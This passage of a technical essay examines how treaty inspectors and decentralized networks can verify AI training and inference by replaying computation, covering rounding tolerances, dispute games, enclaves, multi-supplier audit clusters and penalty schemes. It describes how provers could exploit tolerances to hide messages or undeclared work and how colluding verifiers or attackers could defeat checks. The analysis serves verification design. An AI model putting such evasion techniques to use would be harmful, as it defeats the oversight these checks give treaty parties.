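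That factor of ten is a guess. At the speed of Badash and colleagues' emulator, the same daily sample would take around 16,000 Apple processors instead of about 30 server processors. The comparison is unfair to Cankaya because the server chip has far more cores and the slower emulator has not been optimized, but it still shows how uncertain the hardware requirement is. A verifier with thousands of ordinary processors could probably sample inference this way, but nobody has measured it at scale.

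### Accepting results that are close enough

The verifier can also accept results that are not bit-identical. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimistic protocol designed for inference on models whose weights are available to the verifier. A result stands if each operator's output is within a tolerance. The prover uses Nvidia's ordinary kernels with settings that make its software deterministic, which added 0.3 percent to the running time of Qwen3-8B.

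They derive one set of tolerances from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. If a GPU adds *n* numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₙ one after another, and each addition has a relative error of at most *u*, then the error of the computed sum is at most

γ × (|*x*₁| + |*x*₂| + … + |*x*ₙ|), where γ = (*n* − 1)*u* / (1 − (*n* − 1)*u*).

In 32-bit arithmetic, *u* is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006, and for 4,096 numbers γ is about 0.00024. This allows for the worst case, in which every rounding error goes in the same direction. If the errors are independent and average zero, γ can be about 4*u*√*n*, or 0.000015, and the true error will exceed the bound less than one time in a thousand. Yao and colleagues use this tighter version.

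Real differences between GPUs are even smaller, so the researchers also measured them. They ran each model on 50 inputs, compared the results from four types of GPU at every operator, and recorded the distribution of the differences. They then multiplied the largest differences by three as a safety margin. For language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

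A dispute proceeds like the games described earlier, except that the challenger looks for the first part of the model whose output differs by more than the measured tolerance. If each round splits the disputed part in two, the search takes 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger repeats the equivalent of 0.39 to 1.24 forward passes. Once a single operator remains, the party that reported its result loses immediately if the result is outside the theoretical bound. If the result is inside that bound but outside the measured tolerance, a committee re-runs the operator and votes. This requires an honest majority on the committee, an assumption that refereed delegation was designed to avoid.

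Yao and colleagues then attacked their own protocol. Their attacker knows the model and all the tolerances, and adds small errors at many operators to push the model toward a different answer. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the target was among the answers easiest to reach:

| Model | Worst-case bound | Bound for independent errors | Measured tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
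| ResNet-152 (images) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERT-large (text classification) | 58.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B (language) | 12.6% | 2.4% | 0% |

No attack got past the measured tolerances, even when the researchers tripled them, and the tolerances raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs. These are good results, but zero successes in 1,250 attempts per model is still compatible with a true success rate of about 0.2 percent, and a cleverer attack might do better. The committee is needed because a referee who relied on the theoretical bounds alone would have let through some of the attacks on Qwen3-8B.

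The bounds would need more work to cover the fast arithmetic of large training runs. Yao and colleagues ran their tests in 32 bits with a faster tensor-core mode switched off, and their formulas assume that the chip rounds to the nearest number. Badash and colleagues found that tensor cores cut digits off instead, so their errors tend to lean in one direction rather than average out. Coarser formats would also require wider tolerances, because one rounding to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can introduce a relative error 65,536 times as large as one rounding to 32 bits.

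TOPLOC (Ong et al., 2025) builds the tolerance into the hash. It uses a locality-sensitive hash, which, unlike an ordinary hash, stays similar when the input stays similar, so the verifier can compare short hashes of a model's intermediate results and still allow for rounding. Operators of decentralized training use TOPLOC in reinforcement learning, where untrusted machines generate the answers the model learns from. The verifier doesn't need the same GPU to check whether those answers plausibly came from the right model. Badash and colleagues object that such methods assume, without a formal guarantee, that rounding differences are "small enough" to ignore, and that nobody has shown whether this is safe against an adversary.

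Tolerances are harder to use on weight updates. When Srivastava and colleagues trained the same model on different GPUs in the ordinary way, the weights moved further apart as training went on. A tolerance for the end of a long segment would have to cover all of that drift, and a dishonest prover could change the weights by any amount within it and still pass. The verifier can keep the tolerance narrow by starting each check from a recent state saved by the prover, but then the prover must save states much more often. Yao and colleagues suggest searching first for the disputed step and then for the disputed operator within it, as Verde does, but they have not tested this on training.

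Someone also has to set the tolerances, and Yao and colleagues note that new GPUs or software may require fresh measurements. In a market, a wrong setting leads to some unjustified disputes until the operators correct it. Under a treaty, a prover that wants looser tolerances could insist on including its least consistent chips in the measurements, and the verifier would have trouble proving dishonest intent.

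### What each method asks of the prover

| Method | What the prover has to do | Reported burden | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding logs | Compute in more bits, round after every layer, keep or recreate a log | 20–40% more time; 18–96 MB per step | Fine-tuning GPT-2 (117 million parameters) |
| Emulation | Disclose hardware, software and batch sizes; avoid atomic additions | One extra number per forward pass | Forward pass of Qwen3-4B |
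| Measured tolerances | Use deterministic settings and publish hashes; give the verifier the model | 0.3% more time | Inference with Qwen3-8B |

Only rounding logs have reproduced training runs, and only on models that were small even by 2024 standards. The two lighter methods have little or no track record with training. Using identical GPUs and software on both sides therefore remains the most practical way to replay training.

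### What a state could do with the slack

A client mostly wants a correct answer, and an error in the sixth digit does the client no harm. Providers in a market are tempted to cheat to save money, and it is difficult to save much by changing only the last few digits. The usual ways to cheat cause much larger errors. Yao and colleagues point out that secretly substituting another model, or storing the weights in fewer bits, typically produces errors far outside even the theoretical bounds.

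A state has other motives. Cankaya mentions two ways a covert adversary could use unexplained rounding differences. It could hide messages in ordinary outputs, or modify its software so that a monitored server does additional, undeclared work. Neither requires the declared answers to be noticeably wrong. The attacks on TAO tested whether an adversary could change the model's answer, so their failure is little evidence that these other uses would fail.

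Cankaya also measured what a verifier can still see through the differences between GPUs. He ran jobs on one type of GPU, replayed them on another with one setting misreported, and compared the resulting error with the error that the change of GPU causes by itself. A ratio well above 1 means that the verifier can notice the false report, and a ratio near 1 means that it disappears among the hardware differences:

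| Misreported setting | Ratio when reading the prompt | Ratio when generating text |
|---|---|---|
| How the weights were compressed to 4 bits | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Which attention program ran | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |

A tolerance wide enough for both GPUs would catch the first two false reports and miss the third. Batch size matters to a treaty because extra items in a batch mean extra computation. Replaying on the same GPU or an exact emulator removes the hardware differences, so a false batch size will often produce different bits. But batch-invariant kernels, which make replay easier, also hide how much work the server did at once. Cankaya suggests a treaty could require kernels whose results depend on the batch size.

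Repeating the check doesn't solve the problem if every repetition uses the same tolerance. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, tested this on a workflow in which a language model answers questions and a verifier compares the meaning of two answers. A fixed threshold misclassified only one of 45 pairs from honest runs and one of 105 pairs with an answer to the wrong question. But 27 of 29 fabricated answers to the right question passed, even though the verifier took the median of five re-runs. More re-runs give a better estimate of how far an answer is from the typical one, but they don't help the verifier reject a fabricated answer that is within the threshold.

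A threshold adjusted to each execution caught 19 of the 29, while the best fixed threshold that rejected no honest answers caught nine. The experiment was small and concerned differences in meaning, which are far larger than rounding errors, so its rates do not apply to GPUs. The reasoning still applies, because in both cases the adversary can try to keep its deviations within the verifier's tolerance.

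Supporters of statistical checks can reply that the space a tolerance leaves is limited and that its size can be estimated. Honest rounding errors follow a pattern. If a prover regularly uses the full tolerance, each result will be acceptable, but a verifier who examines thousands of them can detect that they don't fit this pattern. Cankaya accepts part of this reply, writing that the statistical schemes of Karvonen and colleagues and of Rinberg and colleagues can limit how much information an adversary could pass through the outputs, but cannot reduce it to zero.

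Whether a limit is good enough depends on what the treaty restricts. It may be enough for a cap on training compute, because Scher and Thiergart's accounting already allows some unexplained hours, as long as they are too few for a forbidden run, and a verifier could add the slack in the replays to that total. If the treaty depends on keeping information inside a data center, the limit has to cover every output over the life of the agreement, because small leaks add up over billions of answers. Such a treaty therefore has a much stronger reason to require bit-identical replays.

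Exact matching would also stop the prover from blaming a mismatch on an unusual chip. When a result falls just outside a tolerance, the prover can make that claim and ask for a wider margin, and the verifier may be unable to disprove it. If both sides have agreed that the recorded hardware and software determine every bit, the prover has to explain a mismatch by finding a specific error in the record. However, an honest software mistake will also look like a violation until someone finds it.

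## Who re-runs the computation, who judges, and who sees the secrets

An exact replay shows whether two results differ. Finding out which one is right requires that at least one party ran the program honestly and that both accept whoever decides between them. Whoever re-runs the computation must also see its inputs, including the model's weights and training data. In a decentralized network, the client has usually supplied those inputs, and a smart contract often settles the dispute. Two rival states would have to negotiate each of these points.

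### Silence and false accusations

Refereed delegation works if one party is honest, but an open network can't easily guarantee an honest party, because one operator can register under many names. Some networks therefore tie influence to money. EigenAI, a commercial service for running language models, lets anyone challenge a model's answer and sends the challenge to a committee of verifiers. Verifiers who have deposited more money are more likely to be chosen for the committee. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) assumes that honest verifiers hold at least two thirds of the deposits.

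To count as honest in the protocol's sense, a party must also report what it finds. Such a party seems easier to find under a treaty than in a network, because a rival government can't be a false identity of the government it checks and has good reason to expose cheating. But it might keep quiet about a mismatch to protect trade talks or an intelligence source. If the two leading powers both want to exceed a limit on training, each can let the other's declarations pass. No dispute will arise, and the other treaty members will learn nothing unless they have a right to check for themselves.

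A government might also report a mismatch that doesn't exist. Suppose a prover has trained honestly, and a verifier re-runs steps 70,000 to 71,000, gets the declared result and claims otherwise. To start a dispute game, the verifier must commit to a hash that differs from the prover's at step 71,000. Both sides accept the state at step 70,000, so the search will find an operator where they agree on the inputs and disagree on the output. The referee runs that operator and gets the prover's output, whichever operator the verifier chose to lie about. A dispute game therefore exposes a false accusation as reliably as it exposes cheating by a prover, as long as both sides accept the referee.

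A vote protects an honest prover much less than a dispute game does, because in a dispute game false accusers cannot defeat a correct calculation, however many there are. Each member of EigenAI's committee re-runs the disputed request and votes on whether its output matches the original byte for byte. The original stands if at least two thirds of the members vote for it. On a committee of nine that takes six votes, so four hostile members could convict an honest operator even if the other five reproduced its output. Alves and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that two thirds of the members are honest, but states might vote with their allies.

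The game protects a prover only from accusations that go through it. A government could announce a failed replay without committing to any hashes, or claim that its spies had found an undeclared data center. The treaty could at least require an accuser to commit to its own results before anyone treats a failed replay as evidence.

Some mismatches will have innocent causes. Alves and colleagues found in testing that faulty memory made some of their results differ, and they now require error-correcting memory. If a fault had flipped one bit in step 70,437 of the declared run, the prover would lose the dispute game without having cheated. Cankaya's 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, calls this the attribution problem. A government that can always blame a malfunction has less reason to fear detection, but if the verifier treats every malfunction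 as a violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement.

Cankaya recommends testing the system to learn which false alarms are typical. The two sides should also agree in advance on an investigation that demands more disclosure at each stage, until it is clear whether the cause was an error or a deception. A dispute game would help because it finds the operator where the results diverge. A memory fault would usually change only a few numbers at that operator, while substituted weights would change millions.

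### When allies check each other

If the prover and the verifier are allies, they may agree on a false result, and no dispute will arise. The number of states that check a run therefore matters less than whether one of them wants to find a violation. In a treaty between two blocs of two states each, a prover has one ally and two rivals. If the treaty picks the verifier at random from the other three states, it will pick the ally a third of the time. Letting any member challenge any run solves this problem, but more governments will then need some form of access to the prover's secrets.

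An ally could also protect a cheater by challenging its run and losing on purpose. Suppose a prover invented the result of step 70,437. Its ally challenges the run, reports a false hash for step 20,000 and loses. If the treaty shields a prover from further challenges once it has won, nobody will examine the invented step. A verdict should therefore cover only the step that the referee checked.

Allies can also split a forbidden training run among themselves. Shavit points out that each might contribute so few chips that an audit of one state would probably miss them. Suppose inspectors sample enough chips to have a 90 percent chance of catching a state that does the whole run. If ten states with equal stockpiles each do a tenth of the run, the same audit of one state has only about a 21 percent chance of catching that state. Ten honest audits, one in each state, have a 90 percent chance of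 finding at least one of the chips. If allies carry out five of those audits and deliberately overlook the chips, the chance falls to 68 percent. Shavit suggests that an international verifier treat all provers as one large prover, but this takes many more inspections and is probably feasible only for the largest runs.

### Who could act as referee?

A smart contract can settle a dispute because everyone who joined the network accepted its rules beforehand and sent it their deposits. States have no such judge, since a government can reject an international agency's finding. Even blockchains rely on people as a last resort. If colluding verifiers pushed through a false result, Alves and colleagues expect depositors to split off a new version of the blockchain that penalizes the colluders. The closest equivalent in a treaty would be for the other members to leave and form a new agreement.

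The referee in a dispute game has little to decide, because its ruling is a calculation that anyone with the inputs can repeat. If the two sides could publish the inputs of the disputed operation, other governments and universities could check the ruling, and the choice of referee would hardly matter. That choice is difficult mainly because the inputs are secret.

A neutral body, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, could own the computers and employ the staff. Both sides would have to trust the same employees with their secrets, and every intelligence service would have a reason to recruit one of them. The body would also have to buy chips, and in a treaty between the United States and China, the obvious suppliers would be companies from the two countries under inspection.

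In a joint facility, both sides would guard the same computers, so they wouldn't need neutral staff. They would still need to trust the same chips, and Cankaya is pessimistic about this. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding any circuits, by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, and that such changes are almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states would both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

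Each side could instead supply its own hardware and run the computation separately. Neither would have to trust the other's chips, but their results might conflict, and someone would still have to decide which was right.

### How much does a dispute reveal?

Verde's referee can know the model and the data, but a state would refuse to reveal either to a rival, so it matters how much the referee needs to see.

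A model with 8 billion parameters might contain a matrix of 4,096 by 14,336 weights. At 32 bits each, these 58.7 million numbers take up about 235 MB. A referee who repeats the whole multiplication needs all of them, along with the inputs for every token in the batch. But each number in the output is a single sum,

*y* = *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + … + *x*₄₀₉₆*w*₄₀₉₆,

where the *x* values are the inputs for one token and the *w* values are one column of the matrix. If the parties narrow the dispute to one output number, the referee needs only these two vectors, which together take up about 32 KB. The prover must also show that the column belongs to the committed matrix. If it built the Merkle tree with one column per leaf, the proof takes 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

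The parties can narrow the dispute further by comparing running totals, as in Truebit. Another twelve rounds lead to one multiplication and one addition. (On a tensor core that adds eight or sixteen products at once, the smallest step is one such block.) Where the search stops determines how quickly repeated disputes would expose the model:

| Where the search stops | What the referee receives | Size | Disputes needed to expose all weights |
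|---|---|---|---|
| Training step | All weights, the optimizer state and the batch | 96 GB plus the batch | 1 |
| Matrix multiplication | One weight matrix and its inputs | 235 MB plus the inputs | About 136 |
| One output number | Two vectors of 4,096 numbers | 32 KB | About 2 million |
| One multiplication and addition | Two factors and two running totals | 16 bytes | 8 billion |

The last column assumes that each dispute exposes weights that no earlier dispute exposed. A hostile verifier may not need all the weights, though. A false accuser chooses where its results first differ from the prover's, which determines the numbers the referee opens. It could lose a series of disputes on purpose to see the parts of the model that interest it most. A treaty may need a quota on challenges to prevent delays, and that quota would also limit this kind of spying.

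Publishing only the inputs and the output would not keep the weights secret. Each disclosure would give the verifier one equation with 4,096 unknown weights. After 4,096 disclosures about the same column, with sufficiently different inputs, the verifier could solve for that column's weights, apart from small rounding errors.

Hashes also protect small pieces of data less well than large ones. Nobody can recover 96 GB of weights from a hash, but a 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and a fast computer can hash them all within minutes to find the match. If each leaf of a Merkle tree holds one number, the proof for that number includes the hash of its neighbor, so anyone who sees the proof can recover the neighbor too. The prover can prevent this by adding a random string to each number before hashing it. Everyone who re-runs the computation then needs the same strings,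 or honest results will produce different hashes.

Narrowing a dispute still reveals the program, because both sides need the graph of operators before they can compare hashes. A leading developer may value its model's design more than a few thousand weights. Cankaya notes that standard cryptographic proofs for AI models have the same limitation, because they hide the weights but not the architecture.

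The referee needs 32 KB, but the verifier needs a 96 GB checkpoint and a segment's data before any dispute begins. Rival countries therefore need a place to re-run a computation where neither side can take the inputs away.

### A cluster that both sides trust

Shavit's trusted cluster is meant to be such a place. A third party could run it, or the prover and the verifier could oversee it together. After re-running the chosen segments, the cluster reports only "passed" or "failed", and a failure leads to an investigation. The prover must be able to confirm that the cluster has no permanent storage. Shavit suggests building one cluster for each type of AI chip to avoid compatibility problems.

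Scher and Thiergart accept that such a cluster could in principle reveal nothing except the answer, but they worry about achieving this in practice. Both sides must believe that the cluster won't leak, which could require new AI hardware or very strict security. They expect attackers with the resources of a state, perhaps billions of dollars, and compare the sensitivity of the code and weights in some future scenarios to that of the location of nuclear weapons. In 2024 they rated partial re-runs as moderately feasible and estimated that the method would take one to five years to develop.

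Scher and Thiergart also point out that governments can make up for immature technology by granting more access. For example, inspectors could read the code that runs on the chips. To reduce the risk of leaks, they suggest that inspectors with temporary access to code could live on site and have limited contact with their home country. This would need little new technology, but the prover would have to trust people who had seen its code.

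Shavit proposes a way to make the trusted cluster smaller. The verifier could ask the prover for more detail about a segment, such as additional checkpoints within it, and the prover could compute the answers in its own data center, leaving less work for the cluster. Verde's providers do something similar, but its referee has two histories to compare. With only the prover's history, the cluster would have to choose which steps to test. If it re-ran ten of 1,000 steps, it would have a 1 percent chance of catching a single invented step.

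A trusted cluster acts as both verifier and referee. If a bug or hidden flaw makes it wrongly report a failure, an honest prover lacks the second result that refereed delegation would provide.

### Re-running encrypted logs

EigenAI keeps its customers' requests private while allowing others to check the answers. The operator runs the model, encrypts the request and the answer, and publishes the encrypted log with signed hashes of both. The decryption key exists only in pieces, which different verifiers hold, and rebuilding it takes a set number of pieces. If someone formally challenges an answer, the check proceeds as follows:

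1. Each committee member starts a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area of a processor that should keep out even the machine's owner.
2. The processor signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software in the enclave.
3. The holders of the key pieces check the attestation and send their pieces to the enclave.
4. The enclave rebuilds the key, decrypts the log, runs the model again and compares the answers.
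5. The enclave erases the key, and the committee member votes.

In the company's tests, all 10,000 runs on H100s gave identical results, and the deterministic software took about 1.8 percent longer than the usual version. Results from an A100 never matched those from an H100, so operators and verifiers must use the same type of GPU. The tests covered inference. Alves and colleagues give no time or cost for a complete challenge.

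Under a treaty, both sides would have to trust the companies that make the processors. An attestation shows that the signer has a key the manufacturer put into a genuine processor. A government might steal such a key or order a domestic manufacturer to hand it over. It could then pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave, collect the pieces of the decryption key and read the log. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own.

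The location of the enclaves makes this worse because EigenAI's verifiers run the machines that decrypt the logs. Under a treaty, a state's secrets would therefore be on a computer in its rival's possession. According to Shavit, hardware security experts generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation.

Publishing the logs also creates a lasting risk, because a rival can copy them today and decrypt them if it later gets the key. EigenAI replaces its key periodically, which limits how much one stolen key can decrypt, but it can't take back logs that others have copied.

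### Chips from several suppliers

In Cankaya's design, confidential data never leaves the prover's data center, even in encrypted form. Monitoring devices on the data center's network hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the prover keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks a random sample of the hashes, and the prover has to account for them in an auditing environment, a small group of computers inside the data center with no outside connection except a few controlled links:

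1. The verifier's request enters through a link that carries signals in only one direction.
2. The prover supplies the data behind the chosen hashes and the details needed to repeat the computation.
3. Optical splitters send identical copies to at least three clusters. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last.
4. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, re-runs the computation and tests whether the work complied with the rules.
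5. If the clusters agree, a short result goes to both sides. If there is no problem, it may contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about.

The clusters come from different suppliers and share as little hardware design and code as possible, so one flaw is unlikely to affect all of them. Cankaya thinks the whole environment could fit into three server racks.

The prover mainly worries that the verifier's cluster, which handles the prover's secrets, will leak them. A splitter therefore gives the prover a copy of everything that cluster sends, and the prover compares it with its own calculation. The cluster could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of the light. To remove any such message, the prover converts the signal from light to electricity and back, then sends it on at randomized times. The verifier has no reason to trust the prover's converter, so another splitter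 returns a copy of the final signal to the verifier's cluster, which checks that the content is unchanged.

Both sides only have to trust simple parts such as these splitters. The simplest kind is made of fused glass fibers. Inspectors can examine one under a microscope, or swap it out and take it to a laboratory for a closer look.

Each side also needs fast processors for the re-runs, and these are too complex for even their owner to trust completely. Cankaya therefore pairs a fast, untrusted accelerator with a small, trusted device. The trusted device sends the accelerator the inputs but withholds the prover's declared result so that a sabotaged accelerator can't copy it. The trusted device then compares the two results itself. Re-running training would require extra care because the checkpoint at the end of one segment is also the start of the next. An accelerator that had already re-run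 the later segment could still have the earlier segment's declared result in its memory, so the operators would have to wipe that memory or use another accelerator.

Cankaya wants the clusters to emulate the prover's GPU so that different chips produce identical results, but he has not yet demonstrated this for training. Today, all three clusters would probably need GPUs of the prover's type to check a training run, so they could share a hidden flaw.

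### How close is this to refereed delegation?

In Cankaya's design, as in refereed delegation, several parties who distrust each other run the same computation, but there is no referee. If the clusters disagree, no result leaves the auditing environment, and the disagreement triggers an investigation. He treats what happens in that investigation as partly a political question and leaves it out of the design. He cites Verde for getting matching results on different GPUs, but his account of an audit doesn't include a search for the disputed step.

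The clusters have to agree, so any one of them can block a result. This lets an honest cluster stop a false result, but it also lets a cheating prover keep a violation from being confirmed. If the other two clusters find one, the prover's own cluster could report that everything was in order, and the verifier would learn only that the clusters disagreed. A covert adversary couldn't do this often without attracting suspicion, but an unexplained disagreement would harm it much less than a confirmed violation. This tactic wouldn't work under refereed delegation.

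The verifier could also misuse disagreements. Its cluster has access to the prover's secrets and can send one bit per audit to the outside by choosing whether to cause a disagreement. That is far too slow to steal a model, but 256 audits would be enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree on a maximum rate of disagreements.

A dispute game inside the auditing environment would make both tactics less effective. The clusters already have the same inputs, and they could exchange hashes until they had narrowed the disagreement to a single multiplication and addition. The only new information that would have to leave the environment is which cluster was wrong. A prover's cluster that denied a violation after falsifying the re-run would lose the game. A dispute over whether the work complied with the rules could be settled this way only if both sides had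 written the test as a deterministic program. The verifier's cluster could still send a bit by losing on purpose, but each time it would identify itself as the cluster at fault.

The referee in such a game could be a chip that checks hashes, multiplies two numbers and adds a third. That chip would be much closer to the simple electronics that have worked in arms control. Cankaya mentions CIVET, a system for inspecting nuclear warheads. It analyzes radiation data on simple hardware that inspectors can examine, and it tells them only whether the object passed.

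Both the basic design and this addition still need much engineering. Cankaya presents his paper as a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes. He has not settled how to install the rival clusters, power them and feed data into them in a way that neither side can exploit. He also leaves open how many auditing environments to build. If every data center has its own, no confidential data has to leave the site, but each environment is another place that could leak. A few shared ones would be easier to guard, but the prover would have to send them its secrets.

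## Penalties, random checks and deterrence

Replay can expose a cheater, but it deters cheating only if those caught are penalized. Networks do this by confiscating ("slashing") a provider's deposit if its result is false. In EigenAI, described by Alves and colleagues, the challenger gets one share of the slashed deposit and the verifiers who re-ran the work get another. Networks usually destroy the rest, as *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) explains, because otherwise a provider could challenge itself under a second name and get all its money back. False accusations cost money too. In Truebit, a challenger who loses forfeits its deposit, half of which goes to the party it accused.

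EigenAI also has random checks called light audits, in which a client or observer recruits a few randomly chosen verifiers to recompute an answer. Nobody loses a deposit in a light audit, so it costs little, but operators know that someone may be checking even without a complaint.

### When cheating does not pay

Let *p* be the chance that the checks catch a cheater, *L* the cheater's loss if they do, and *G* its gain if they don't. Measured against honest work, the expected profit from cheating is

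(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*.

Cheating does not pay when this is negative, which means that

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*.

Suppose the prover in the running example falsifies one of its 100 segments, and the verifier replays five at random. If a falsified segment always fails replay, *p* is 5 percent, and *L* must exceed 0.95/0.05, or 19, times *G*. If the prover falsifies ten segments and the verifier checks twenty, the chance that all twenty are honest is

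(90/100) × (89/99) × … × (71/81) ≈ 0.095.

The verifier then catches the prover about 90 percent of the time, and a loss of about a tenth of *G* is enough.

| False segments | Segments checked | Chance of detection (*p*) | *L* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5% | 19 × *G* |
| 1 | 20 | 20% | 4 × *G* |
| 10 | 5 | 42% | 1.4 × *G* |
| 10 | 20 | 90% | 0.1 × *G* |

If the verifier replays only one segment, as in Gensyn's random-interval variant of Verde, the loss must exceed 99 times the gain.

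These multiples are affordable in a network because *G* is small. *SEDULity* (2025), a design for a blockchain that trains models, assumes that a dishonest prover invents some stages of a job to avoid the cost of computing them. In the running example, inventing one segment saves 1 percent of the cost of the run, so a deposit of 19 percent of that cost is enough when the verifier checks five segments. The same deposit also deters larger frauds, because each additional false segment adds only another 1 percent of the run's cost to the gain while making detection more likely.

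A state's gain may depend little on how many segments it falsifies. A single segment of 1,000 steps could hide training on forbidden pathogen data, and the state would have a strong incentive to fit the violation into as few segments as possible.

The condition also assumes that a cheater gains nothing if caught. A network can ensure this by withholding payment, but a state that has trained a forbidden model still has the model after the verifier finds out. Deterring that state therefore requires *pL* > *G*. This raises the required loss from 19 to 20 times *G* when the chance of detection is 5 percent, and from about 0.1 to 1.1 times *G* when it is 90 percent. However much the verifier checks, the penalty must exceed the value of the model.

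### Who checks when nobody cheats?

A verifier whose only income is a share of cheaters' deposits earns nothing when everyone is honest, but it still pays for the computing. It will therefore eventually stop checking, and cheating will become profitable again. Blockchain researchers call this the verifier's dilemma. Landis (2023) concludes in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* that it is a significant problem for rollups.

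Mamageishvili and Felten, who work at Arbitrum's developer, calculate that if both parties seek profit, the provider will cheat at random, just often enough that the verifier gains nothing by changing how often it checks. In their example, a check costs $1, the provider's deposit is $1 million, and a verifier that misses a false claim loses $100,000. About one in 1.1 million of the provider's claims is then false, but a single undetected false claim could let the provider steal $1 billion.

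In this model, the verifier checks less often when the deposit is larger, because the provider cheats less. It checks 99.9 percent of claims with a deposit of $1 million, but only half with a deposit of $1 billion. Adding verifiers can increase cheating. With twelve verifiers instead of one, each checks about 44 percent of the time, and false claims become nearly four times as common. A treaty that lets every member check every run could have the same problem if each government leaves the work to the others, so it should assign each check to someone.

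Truebit's answer is to plant errors for verifiers to find. Teutsch and Reitwießner describe the procedure:

1. The Solver commits to two answers, one correct and one wrong.
2. A random draw determines which answer the Solver must submit. It combines a secret number from the Solver with a number from the next block on Ethereum, and selects the wrong answer about once in 1,000 tasks.
3. Verifiers decide whether to challenge the answer before they learn the result of the draw.
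4. The Solver reveals its secret number. A Verifier who challenged a planted error wins a jackpot, and the client still receives the correct answer.

A Verifier who checks every task will find one planted error per thousand tasks on average. If each check costs $10, the jackpot must be at least $10,000. Truebit's clients pay for the jackpots through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 5 to 50 times the cost of the task.

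Such large jackpots also attract attackers. An attacker could check tasks honestly until it found a planted error, then challenge that error under a hundred names. Truebit halves the payment to each challenger for every additional one, so the extra challenges would leave almost nothing for anyone. Honest Verifiers might then give up, leaving the attacker free to submit a false answer of its own. As a defense, Teutsch and Reitwießner propose that Verifiers choose tasks at random and stay as long as the expected jackpots cover their costs. They calculate that with an average of five honest Verifiers per task, at least one will check any given answer more than 99 percent of the time.

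Other designers avoid jackpots. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes hiring several solvers for each task and requiring each to submit a result. Conway and colleagues use an attention challenge, which *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) attributes to Arbitrum. Each verifier hashes the correct answer together with its own address and must respond if the hash is below a threshold. A verifier that has not computed the answer cannot tell whether it has to respond, and it pays a penalty if it fails to respond when it should. If a check costs a tenth of a cent and one verifier in a thousand has to respond, a penalty of just over $1 makes checking worthwhile.

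The attention challenge takes little compute for a single answer from a language model, but for a training run it would require every verifier to repeat the whole run. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines partial replay with planted "flags" that verifiers earn money for finding, which rewards them for checking even if no prover cheats.

Treaty inspections avoid most of the verifier's dilemma because inspectors receive a salary whether or not anyone cheats, and a rival government wants to know whether cheating occurred even without a reward for checking. But Teutsch and Reitwießner rejected simply paying verifiers to check, because payment alone gives them no reason to check properly, and salaried inspectors could also become careless after years without a violation.

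Planted errors might therefore be useful under a treaty as a test of the inspectors. The prover could submit a few deliberately false segments after giving a neutral party a sealed list of them, along with the correct versions. The prover would have to hand over the list before the verifier chose which segments to check, or it could later pass off a real violation as a planted one. The share of planted errors that inspectors caught would give both sides a measured value for *p*. Without such a test, a long series of passed replays could mean either that the prover is honest or that the inspection doesn't work.

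### Proof of Sampling

A network can order random checks itself instead of waiting for volunteers to look for fraud. In *Proof of Sampling*, Zhang and Wang (2024) propose this for networks that run AI models. A randomly selected server answers a request. With a fixed probability *t*, the protocol has another random server answer the same request. If the two answers match, both servers get paid. If not, the other servers vote on which one was wrong, and the dishonest server loses its deposit.

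Let *C* be the cost of computing an answer, *R* the payment for it and *S* the deposit. Suppose the cheater controls a share *r* of all servers. A server that invents an answer saves *C*. The protocol catches it if it orders a check and the other server is not an accomplice, which has a probability of *t*(1 − *r*). The cheater then loses both its payment and its deposit, so cheating does not pay when

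*t*(1 − *r*)(*R* + *S*) > *C*.

In Zhang and Wang's example, the payment is 1.2 times the computing cost, the deposit is 150 times that cost, and the cheater controls 10 percent of the servers. Checking just over 0.735 percent of answers is then enough to deter cheating.

They claim that under this condition, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to work honestly. In a Nash equilibrium, no participant can do better by changing only its own strategy. For comparison, they calculate that 0.98 percent of answers would be undetected frauds in an optimistic system with similar payments. They write that Proof of Sampling would eliminate fraud with less than 1 percent extra computing "if all nodes are rational".

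That qualification matters because a server that cheated anyway would go undetected more than 99 percent of the time. Zhao and colleagues criticize the protocol for its low detection rate and high deposits. Zhang and Wang also assume that dishonest servers never give matching answers unless they collude. But the protocol makes execution deterministic, so two servers could produce the same wrong answer if they independently saved compute by substituting the same model.

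The protocol can deter rational, profit-seeking servers only if its designers know how much those servers could gain by cheating. In the example, a caught cheater loses 151.2*C*, and an accomplice protects it from one check in ten. Its expected loss is therefore at most about 136*C*, even if the protocol checks every answer. A server that gained 200*C* from a false answer, and kept the gain after detection, would still profit.

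### What a state would lose

Teutsch and Reitwießner acknowledge that no penalty can deter every attacker, because Truebit cannot determine what a false answer is worth outside the network. In their example, a result determines who receives 1,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, but the Solver's deposit is only 10 ether. They leave it to the client to demand a larger deposit in such cases.

Nobody could set a suitable deposit to deter a government from cheating to gain a strategic lead in AI. It might agree to put a few billion dollars in escrow, but it could value a lasting military or economic advantage far more. It would also be reluctant to risk losing a painful sum to a possible false alarm.

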